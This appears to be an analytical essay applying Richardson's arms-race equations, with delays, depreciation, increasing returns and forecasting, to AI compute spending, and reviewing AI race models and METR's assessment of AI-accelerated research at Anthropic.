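Chips also have to be replaced. A $40,000 chip with a four-year life costs its owner $10,000 a year in depreciation, as Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* This gives a fatigue coefficient of 0.25 a year, before any other burden. The match with Richardson's term is only approximate, because accountants write the chip down to zero in four equal steps. A drag of 0.25x instead shrinks the remaining stock continuously at a rate of 25% a year, leaving 37% of the original after four years.

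| Basis for the estimate | Life in years | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic investors | 3 | 0.33 |
| Rajgopal's example | 4 | 0.25 |
| Companies' accounts | 6 | 0.17 |
| Physical life (Zeoli) | 7–9 | 0.11–0.14 |

The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips will last. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the firms' assumptions are unreasonable. The hardware does survive. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster that had to replace only six of its 1,056 chips, although it had run some of them for less than five months. He adds that a chip earns most of its money early, before better ones arrive.

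Which figure to use depends on what x measures. If x counts working chips, a longer life is right and the drag is small, but the drag is much larger if x measures what the chips can earn. The falling cost of AI makes this gap wider than it was for warships.

Depreciation barely restrains a fleet that is growing very fast. A firm that starts the year with 100 units, loses 25 and wants to finish with 330 has to buy 255, so replacements are about a tenth of its purchases. To grow by only 10%, it has to buy 35, and replacements are about 70%. Carpinelli and colleagues expect frequent replacement to keep depressing free cash flow even if the investments are profitable, and most of that effect will come after the boom slows.

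### When fatigue turns negative

Now suppose that each dollar of equipment earns r dollars a year after running costs. The firm reinvests a share s of those earnings, and the equipment loses a share d of its value each year. If nothing else depends on the firm's own stock, its fatigue coefficient is:

a = d − sr

Weapons earn nothing, so for them a equals d. For AI, Carpinelli and colleagues find that a fully used data centre pays for itself in about a year at current rents, so r is about 1. With d at 0.25, a is negative if the firm reinvests more than a quarter of what its equipment earns. Earnings from the firm's existing equipment then help pay for its growth.

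Company results suggest a lower return. Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39%, or about $52 billion more at an annual rate. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was roughly $135 billion, so each dollar spent that year corresponds to about 38 cents of extra yearly revenue. At that rate, Amazon would have to reinvest two-thirds of the new revenue for *a* to be negative, even if running costs were zero. The comparison is rough, because some of the money went on warehouses and unfinished data centres, and some of the revenue has nothing to do with AI. Still, it shows that the sign of *a* depends on prices and use, which can change within a year or two.

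The AI labs offer stronger signs of growth that pays for itself. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue means more money for compute, which he calls a flywheel. But the labs also raise money from investors, so we can't count all their compute spending as reinvested revenue.

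With a negative fatigue coefficient, Richardson's stability condition stops working. Take two identical rivals with fatigue coefficients of −0.2, reaction coefficients of 0.1 and no grievances. Then ab is 0.04 and kl is 0.01, so ab is greater than kl, as the condition requires. But each side's growth is now:

dx/dt = 0.1y + 0.2x

Every term is positive, so both sides grow. If each starts with 10 units, each has about 200 after ten years. The formula for λ gives 0.3 and 0.1, both positive, so any disturbance grows.

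The reason is that ab − kl is the product of the two values of λ. A positive product means only that they have the same sign. Their sum is −(a + b), so both are negative only if a second condition also holds:

a + b > 0

Richardson's equations are stable when ab exceeds kl and a + b is positive, where a and b are the rivals' fatigue coefficients and k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other's spending. Richardson never needed to state the second condition, because he assumed that a and b were positive. If k and l are positive, both conditions can hold only when a and b are both positive. One rival whose spending pays for itself, giving it a negative fatigue coefficient, is therefore enough to make the pair unstable. For example, if a is −0.1 and b is 0.5, ab is negative and can't exceed kl.

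This kind of growth would continue even if the rivalry ended. If the two sides in the example stopped reacting to each other, their growth rate would fall from 30% a year to 20%, and each would still reach about 74 units after ten years. An agreement between governments or firms would slow the buildup, but only customers, lenders or physical limits could stop it. The return r should fall as data centres become plentiful and rents drop. Once r is below d, even a firm that reinvests everything has a positive fatigue coefficient again.

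Between firms, k can be negative too, because a firm that loses customers to a better model has less to invest. Suppose both fatigue coefficients are −0.2 as before, both reaction coefficients are −0.1, and the firms start with 105 and 95 units. After ten years they have about 372 and 171, and the smaller firm reaches zero after about 15 years. With reaction coefficients of +0.1, they have about 2,022 and 1,995 after ten years. The product kl is the same in both cases, so Richardson's condition doesn't distinguish a race in which rivals stay nearly level from one that ends with a single firm.

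### Increasing returns and more than one equilibrium

The fatigue coefficient can be negative without increasing returns, which occur when each additional dollar of equipment earns more than the last. A firm that earns 40 cents a year on every dollar of equipment, whether it owns $1 billion or $100 billion of it, has constant returns and can still pay for its own growth.

Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argued that modern weapons had increasing returns to scale because so much of their value lay in electronics, computers and software. If a guidance program costs $1 billion to write and almost nothing to copy, the cost per missile falls as more missiles use it. Brito and Intriligator concluded that Richardson's model, which in their view assumes constant or diminishing returns, should be replaced.

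Their main reason is that increasing returns can produce several stable equilibria. As an invented example, take the stable race from before, with reaction coefficients of 0.3, fatigue coefficients of 0.5 and grievances of 10, which settles at 50 units each. Suppose that a country with more than 80 units can use mass production, which lets it add another 20 units a year. Two countries that start below 80 still settle at 50, but two that start above 80 settle at 150, even though their fears and grievances are the same. If only one starts above 80, the other responds by building past 80 too, and both end at 150.

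This means that arms control can have a lasting effect. Richardson's stable race has only one equilibrium, so if both sides cut their arms and nothing else changes, they build back up to it. In the example, if a treaty brought both countries from 150 to 70, they would then drift down to 50 on their own. Brito and Intriligator say that both sides may be better off at the lower equilibrium.

They also expected rivals to specialise and trade weapons with each other, and third countries to sell to both sides. Something like this happens in AI, where Google now sells its own AI chips to cloud firms and AI labs it competes with, and Nvidia has customers in both the United States and China. Smith points out that increasing returns also strengthen whoever is already ahead in a technology, which gives the others a reason to turn to different means. His example is terrorism.

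Large AI developers can have increasing returns in selling a model and diminishing returns in improving it. A model costs a great deal to train, but its owner can then serve a million customers without training it again. However, the best-known regularity in AI research is that performance tends to rise as a power of compute. In the square-root case from Jensen and colleagues, doubling the compute improves performance by only 41%.

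In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows at a faster rate each year, mostly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Anthropic's revenue was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, so the combined rate would have risen, and looked like increasing returns, even if neither company had sped up. Anthropic also started out smaller, whereas an advantage to the leader would predict faster growth at the larger company.

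### AI that speeds up AI research

Research could bring increasing returns of another kind. If better models help researchers build even better ones, each advance speeds up the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August 2026 looking for this effect. It examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the main findings. METR's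 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

AI progress becomes a runaway process only if each improvement helps research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one, so a single doubling in its pace is not yet a runaway process. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce that doubling. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Testing ideas takes compute as well as researchers' labour, and if the two matter about equally, the labour has to be worth four to nine times as much. Because the easy ideas are found first, she settles on roughly ten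 times.

Getting twice the progress from ten times the labour is a steeply diminishing return. Cotra is still alarmed, because the labour comes from models that keep improving. She calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that models will add to research labour faster than ideas get harder to find, and one doubling of progress is not enough to establish that.

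The acceleration may have had other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

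This disagreement matters more for Richardson's equations than the exact speed-up does. If the acceleration needs more and more research compute, Anthropic has to pay for it, and limits on cash, chips and power still apply. If it comes mostly from AI labour, those limits are much weaker. The fatigue coefficient could then become more negative as x grows, if x stands for capability.

A new method can nearly double the pace of AI progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI also may not yet be able to speed up every part of research. One example, from the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, supposes that half the work is coding and the other half can't go any faster. Even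 instant coding would then at most double the output.

### Whether followers can keep up

If increasing returns favour the leader, its lead should grow. But the gap between American and Chinese models on the Arena rankings narrowed until early 2026, even though the United States had far more compute. Distillation and the falling cost of running models give rivals part of the leader's return.

Those rankings cover only released models, most of which came out before the period in which METR found the fastest progress. Also, if the leader's pace doubles, a follower that stays nine months behind in time will be twice as far behind in capability. If the follower doesn't speed up at all, after another year it will be 21 months of progress behind, measured at the old pace.

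Secrecy would help the leader keep such an advantage. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes its methods would also work for its competitors, so the advantage may last only as long as the methods stay secret.

Some followers have already turned to other ways of competing, as we would expect from Brito and Intriligator's argument. Chinese developers pursue kinds of progress that need less compute, and the Chinese state funds domestic chips. However, American export controls would have given them reason to do both even if returns to AI investment were not increasing.

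## Delay, large projects and anticipation

In Richardson's equations, each side responds to the other immediately and arms continuously. Real rivals take time to notice a change, agree on a response and build it. Much of what they build comes in large projects, and they often act on what they expect the other side to have later.

### Hill's delay

Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, was perhaps the first to put a delay into the equations. In his version, every level of arms affects growth τ years late:

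dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

Here y(t − τ) is the rival's level τ years ago. The delay does not move the equilibrium, because levels are constant there and the rival's past level equals its current one. But a delay can stop the two countries from returning to equilibrium.

In the stable race described earlier, the fatigue coefficients are 0.5, the reaction coefficients are 0.3 and the equilibrium is 50 units each. Without a delay, the gap between the countries shrinks at a yearly rate of 0.8 times its current size, whereas with a three-year delay the rate is 0.8 times the gap's size three years earlier.

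Suppose the first country has had 60 units and the second 40 for the past three years. For the next three, both act on a gap of 20, so the second gains 16 units a year on the first. The gap closes after 15 months, but both countries keep adjusting as if it were still open, and after three years the second is 28 units ahead. Its lead peaks at 38 units a little over a year later. The first country then overtakes it and, a little under ten years from the start, leads by 66 units. On the next swing, the first country's arms would have to fall below zero.

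The combined total stays at 100 units, so an analyst who added the two sides together, as Richardson did, would see no change.

### How much delay the equations can tolerate

Hill gave a condition for the equilibrium to stay stable, and a recent paper corrects it. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, prove that if ab is greater than kl, the equilibrium is stable only as long as τ is less than:

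τ₋ = π/(4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

In the example, ab − kl is 0.16 and the square root is 0.6, so the limit is π/0.64 × 0.4, or about 1.96 years. Hill's condition gives a limit three times as long, about 5.9 years, so it would class the three-year example as stable.

The formula comes from looking for swings that neither grow nor shrink. These first become possible when the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, so that the countries are still correcting at full strength when the gap reaches zero. At the limit in the example, a full cycle therefore takes about 7.9 years. With the three-year delay, a full cycle takes about eleven years, and each cycle is three times as large as the one before.

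For two identical countries, the formula simplifies to π/(2(a + k)), so stronger reaction and heavier fatigue both shorten the tolerable delay. If the fatigue coefficients double from 0.5 to 1, the race without delay becomes calmer, but the tolerable delay falls from 1.96 years to 1.21. The extra fatigue makes each country cut harder in response to a burden it may no longer have.

Past the limit, the swings in Hill's equations grow forever. Faria and Martynyuk also study a version in which hostility depends nonlinearly on the level of arms. If hostility grows more slowly once arsenals are very large, the swings can settle into a regular cycle. If it grows faster, even a small disturbance can set off an escalation. They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This goes further than their mathematics, which models levels of arms, not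 war.

McGinnis and Williams found that after an unexpected shock, American and Soviet military spending both rose and fell in cycles, although the rivalry as a whole was stable. The American cycle was shorter than the Soviet one. A delay could explain the cycles but not their different lengths, because in Hill's equations both countries' cycles are equally long. The difference suggests that domestic timetables for elections or budgets played some part.

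### When only the rival's arms are out of date

Hill's countries respond late to their own arms as well as to their rival's. A defence ministry might need two years to find out what its enemy has, but it can count its own missiles today. If only the news about the rival is late, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by + h

This small change removes the limit. If ab is greater than kl, the equilibrium is now stable however long the delay is.

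The proof is short. As before, look for disturbances that grow or shrink at a rate λ, which may now include an imaginary part that represents swings. The rate has to satisfy:

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl e^(−2λτ)

The delay appears twice because the rival responds late to an increase, and the first side then responds late to the rival. Suppose a disturbance does not die away, so the real part of λ is zero or positive. Then λ + a has a size of at least a, and λ + b has a size of at least b, so the left side has a size of at least ab. On the right, e^(−2λτ) has a size of at most 1, so the right side has a size of at most kl. Since ab is greater than kl, the two sides cannot be equal. Every λ therefore has a negative real part, and every disturbance dies away.

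The delay still slows everything down. With news two years old, an excess in the two countries' combined arms takes nearly six years to halve instead of three and a half. Late news doesn't stop a runaway race, but it gives the two sides more time. In the race with reaction coefficients of 0.6, the same delay cuts long-run growth from 10% a year to just under 5%, so arms double about every fifteen years instead of every seven.

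The result extends to more than two rivals. *Stability in a Linear Delay System Without Instantaneous Negative Feedback* (So, Tang and Zou, 2002) restates a theorem that covers any number of rivals, with a different delay for each pair. The theorem implies that if identical rivals would settle without delays, they also settle when each hears about the others late.

So and colleagues then prove a stability condition for the case in between, in which a country responds slightly late to its own arms. In the example, the condition guarantees stability if this lag is below about 1.1 years, however old the news about the rival is. The real limit may be higher, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

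### Lead times in AI

Rivals can learn about each other's data centres fairly quickly. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large American sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and anyone else can do the same. A rival may therefore know about a site a year or more before it opens. Chips are easier to hide, so information about them may come later and be less reliable.

Delivery takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

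Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the data center building takes to construct. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, which lower the voltage from long-distance lines. *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports lead times of six years for gas turbines, and *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) says that new gas turbine orders will be delivered in 2032.

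| Step | Time | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of a rival's new site | Often known before it opens | Response to the rival only |
| Building a large AI site (GlobeSt) | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Delivery of a firm's own capacity |
| Large power transformer (Global Data Center Hub) | About 2.5 years | Delivery |
| Transformer linking a power plant to the grid (Global Data Center Hub) | About 2.8 years | Delivery |
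| New gas turbine (EconoTimes) | About 6 years | Delivery |

Cottier and Bye assume that installing chips adds about four months. A chip shortage can add a long wait before that, and an even longer one if the shortage can only end with a new chip factory.

These times overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. Sites can open in two years despite the longer wait for transformers because developers order the equipment early, sometimes before a project has a customer.

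### Whether firms count what they have on order

A delivery delay can produce Hill's equations, which have the delay on both terms, even when a firm knows exactly what it owns. Suppose a firm decides how much to order based on its own and its rival's current capacity, and the order arrives three years later. The capacity arriving in any year then depends on what both firms had three years earlier.

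In that version, AI's lead times look dangerous. If the four American cloud firms had the earlier reaction coefficient of 0.25 and a fatigue coefficient of 0.8, just high enough for them to settle if there were no delay, the tolerable delay would be about 1.5 years. That is shorter than the average wait for an electrical transformer.

But a sensible firm also counts what it has already ordered. Let X be its capacity installed or on order, and Y the same for its rival. If the firm places new orders according to X, then, leaving wear aside:

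dX/dt = ky − aX + g

The rival's installed capacity, y, is everything it had installed or ordered τ years ago, which is Y(t − τ). This gives the equation in which only the rival's level is delayed, so the equilibrium is stable at any delay when ab is greater than kl. The same three-year delay can therefore cause growing swings or none, depending on whether firms subtract their outstanding orders before placing new ones.

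Large companies keep track of their orders, so Hill's version probably exaggerates the danger for them. It may fit governments better, since one ministry can fund new sites without taking into account what another has already promised.

Wear also makes swings less likely. Chips lose value as they age, whether or not anyone makes a decision, so this part of the fatigue term acts without delay. If half of the fatigue coefficient of 0.5 comes from wear and firms still ignore their outstanding orders, the tolerable delay rises from 1.96 years to about 4.2. That is longer than the wait for a transformer but shorter than the wait for a new turbine.

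None of this helps if the fatigue coefficient is negative, because the equations are then unstable even without a delay.

Long contracts limit how far a firm can cut back if a rival slows down. Global Data Center Hub describes how the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed a twenty-year agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. The two years are part of a delivery delay, while the twenty-year agreement is the commitment that limits Microsoft. A firm with such contracts can expand faster than it can shrink, so AI spending may respond more to a rival's expansion than to its restraint, as Rattinger suspected of weapons.

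### Spending in large blocks

A data centre is also a much larger unit than a missile. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that one typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including about $30 billion for computing hardware.

This matters more for smaller spenders. The four American cloud firms plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, enough for about 17 such gigawatts if all of it went on AI. One site more or less would change their total by about 6%, so a smooth equation is a fair approximation. Alibaba's programme comes to about $18 billion a year, so at the same prices a single gigawatt would take up almost two and a half years of its spending.

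A one-gigawatt site is also large relative to a smaller country's power supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 90% of Britain's generating capacity, so one gigawatt is about 3%. A British government could hardly use sites of this size to respond to a rival in small steps.

Suppose a firm's reaction coefficient is 0.05 and its rival has 10 gigawatts. Under Richardson's equation, the firm adds half a gigawatt a year in response. If it builds only in whole gigawatts, it might build nothing in the first year and a full one-gigawatt site in the second. A regression on yearly figures would show no reaction in one year and twice the expected reaction in the next, even though the firm was following the equation as closely as it could. Building in phases reduces the problem. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's large site in Louisiana,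 to start operating in January 2028, with no clear date for the rest.

Developers may also stop between blocks to decide whether to continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a hypothetical developer that wants to use a thousand times as much compute and could scale up in three tenfold steps, checking after each one whether the results justified the next. Its spending would then depend partly on how well its last model turned out, which neither of Richardson's reaction terms includes.

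### Model releases

A model release can change, within a day, what people expect from AI without changing how much compute anyone has. DeepSeek's R1 did this in January 2025. In the equations, such a release changes the grievance term or the reaction coefficient instead of x or y. With a delivery delay, it affects capacity only much later.

Suppose a release doubles both grievance terms in the stable example, moving the equilibrium from 50 units each to 100. If delivery takes two years, capacity stays at 50 for those two years and then starts to climb. An analyst looking only at installed capacity would see no initial response to the release and might attribute the later rise to some event in the second year.

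Orders and spending plans are a better place than installed compute to look for a reaction to a release, because they would show it sooner. However, firms can revise their plans before spending the money.

### Acting on forecasts

If capacity takes three years to arrive, a planner who responds to the rival's present level is preparing for the wrong date. Firms and governments therefore try to forecast what the rival will have. The simplest method is to assume that the rival will keep adding arms at its present rate. Looking θ years ahead, the first equation becomes:

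dx/dt = k(y + θ dy/dt) − ax + g

The country now responds to how fast its rival is growing as well as to what it has. Brito and Intriligator warned that when countries predict future arms from current levels and rates of change, the stability of the equilibrium is in question. In Richardson's equations one can work out when it fails. If both countries forecast in this way, λ has to satisfy:

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl(1 + θλ)²

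When ab is greater than kl, the equilibrium is stable only if klθ² is below 1 and 2klθ is below a + b. For two identical countries, the first condition is stricter and requires θ to be less than 1/k. If their reaction coefficient k is 0.3, the equilibrium is stable only if they look less than about 3.3 years ahead.

Within that limit, forecasting can make an excess in arms shrink faster. If both countries look two years ahead, an excess in their combined arms halves in about 1.4 years instead of 3.5, because each sees the other cutting and expects further cuts. Beyond the limit, each country responds to an increase in the other's growth with a larger increase in its own. If both look four years ahead, a disturbance to their combined arms nearly triples every year.

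A forecast can also compensate for outdated information. If the latest figure for a rival is two years old and the rival was then adding 5 units a year, adding 10 units gives a fair estimate of what it has now. Problems arise when planners project far beyond the present, as they must when they order turbines that take six years to arrive.

But a straight-line projection is a crude forecast. A planner who expects the rival to slow down as costs rise, or to respond to the planner's own purchases, would not set off this spiral. Williams and McGinnis assumed that the superpowers forecast in this better way.

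Companies in AI often try to forecast customer demand as well as their rivals' actions. Chevron ordered turbines early, betting that someone would need the electricity. If several companies make the same bet, their orders rise together before any of them has built capacity that the others could react to.

### Coefficients that drift

Forecasting can also make a reaction coefficient appear to change when the country's attitude has not. Suppose a country responds with a coefficient of 0.1 to the level it expects its rival to have in two years, and forecasts that level by extending the rival's current growth in a straight line. If the rival is growing at 10% a year, the forecast is 1.2 times its present level, and a regression on present levels would give a coefficient of 0.12. If growth speeds up to 100% a year, the forecast is three times the present level, and the regression would give 0.3.

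Rhodium Group projects roughly this kind of change in China's AI spending, with growth slowing from 103% in 2026 to about 39% in 2027. A country that reacted to China by the rule above would appear to have a coefficient of 0.31 in 2026 and 0.18 in 2027.

The delay is also getting longer. At first, AI developers needed only to rent small amounts of compute, but Epoch AI notes that larger projects required them to buy tens of thousands of chips, and then to build data centres and expand chip production, with longer lead times at each stage. A regression that assumes a one-year lag might detect a reaction in the early years but miss the same reaction later, when it takes three years to appear.

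Competition also affects the delay, so a single constant τ cannot describe it. Rivals wait in the same queue, and when one company reacts more strongly and orders more gas turbines, the others wait longer. At the end of 2025, worldwide orders stood at 110 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes, while manufacturers had the capacity to make 60 to 70. But high demand eventually shortens the queue. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the three main manufacturers are expanding production and that an Italian competitor has re-entered the American market. Meanwhile, developers are buying used turbines or industrial boilers.

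Military budgets can shift just as abruptly. Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko (2026) fitted a yearly version of Richardson's equations to Ukraine and Russia in *Forecasting Defense Spending of Conflicting Parties under Uncertainty*. Both countries' spending jumped in 2022, which made the model's forecasts inaccurate, so the researchers started the data in that year. That left four years of actual spending and one of planned budgets. Restarting the data after a break is reasonable, but it leaves too few figures to test the model, and AI may have such breaks every year or two.

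If the coefficients change over time, arms can keep growing even when Richardson's stability condition holds every year. Suppose two countries have fatigue coefficients of 0.4. In odd years the first reacts to the second with a coefficient of 0.9, while the second reacts with a coefficient of 0.1, and in even years they swap. Every year ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.09, so the condition holds. Yet their arms eventually grow by about 19% every two years, because each country's average reaction coefficient, 0.5, exceeds its fatigue coefficient.

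Faria and Martynyuk give a stricter condition that guarantees stability when coefficients change and there is no delay. The product ab must stay above (k + l)²/4 by a fixed margin. In the example, (k + l)²/4 is 0.25, so the condition fails. AI developers might behave like these two countries if each spends heavily after a rival's release puts it behind and eases off once it regains the lead. An analyst who estimated their coefficients in any one year could conclude that the race was stable even as their spending kept growing.

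## Models built on a lead or a finish line

If a developer spends heavily after a rival overtakes it and eases off once it is ahead again, it is responding to the gap between them. Richardson's equations can reproduce this only if their coefficients keep changing. Several other models are based on this gap, or on a prize for whoever finishes first, and each departs from at least one of Richardson's assumptions.

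### Research races

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models research on new weapons, while Richardson's equations describe the weapons a country already has. In Koubi's model, a country's research effort depends on how far it is ahead of or behind its rival. Richardson instead assumed that countries react to the absolute size of the other side's arsenal. If effort depended only on the gap, a country with 90 units facing a rival with 100 would try exactly as hard as one with 990 facing a rival with 1,000. In Richardson's equations, the reaction term is ten times as large in the second case.

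Koubi tested the idea on American weapons programmes and found that they sped up when the United States thought it was falling behind. The American response to the supposed missile gap of 1960 fits this pattern.

However, the evidence does not clearly favour a model based on the gap over one based on the rival's level. When a rival builds quickly, its level rises and the other side falls behind, so Richardson's equations also predict that the other side will speed up. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need periods when both arsenals grew but the gap stayed the same. The test also covers only one of the two rivals. And officials who want money for a weapon have a reason to say that their country is behind, so some of the perceived gaps may have been arguments for programmes they already wanted.

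### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

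Each capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when:

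s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, and would rather take that risk than lose. A leader that is 0.8 ahead runs only a 20% risk, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

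Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk for two teams is 67% when both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and 50% when neither team knows even its own. Armstrong and colleagues did not expect more information to increase the risk.

This model has almost nothing that corresponds to a growing arms level. Capability is fixed, each team chooses its safety level once, and no one spends money, so the model can't predict an AI budget. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by each lowering its safety a little in response to the others, which would be an action-reaction process in precautions rather than arms. The percentages also depend on assuming that each unit of safety offsets exactly one unit of capability, and nobody has measured µ or e for real developers.

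### Does falling behind make people take risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

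The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later exploratory analysis.

The finding is also fragile. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimate reverses, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another unsafe choice.

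The evidence that players responded to their opponent's last move is stronger. An unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80% (p = 0.002). This looks more like Richardson's reaction to a rival than a reaction to a gap, although the players were choosing risks rather than budgets.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models as players. Models that took risks equally often overall could respond quite differently to being ahead or behind. Some also reproduced the rules accurately but tracked the state of the race poorly, so those models' choices are weak evidence about strategy.

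### Firms that can slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would do this out of self-interest.

In this model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Each firm's capability accumulates over time, like arms in Richardson's equations. A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

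Development has no direct cost in this model, so there is no fatigue term, and only the fear of disaster can slow a firm down. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always go at full speed. In the second, a firm that is behind goes at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Only the first pattern is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only the second is when the risk is high.

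Suppose two equally capable firms would each increase profits by 20% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk. Assuming the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, they do better by both keeping pace with safety only if that risk exceeds 10% a year. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, the risk only has to exceed 2% a year.

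In the racing pattern, each firm goes as fast as it can whatever its rival does, so Richardson's reaction coefficient would be zero, as in Eiswert's account of the cloud firms.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made things worse, because the teams in the Armstrong model choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Whether openness between labs helps therefore depends on whether the labs can change course in time.

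Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find cases where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Their two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster. When the states are nearly level and do not give disaster much weight, both race. A state with a comfortable lead can find it worthwhile to pause even when the state behind it, giving disaster the same weight, would still race. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and the other values are assumptions. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that governments might come to fear disaster more, but neither measures how any government weighs disaster against losing the race.

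### RAND's model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), replaces arms levels with a single choice. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of the two will develop AGI first and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B.

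If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

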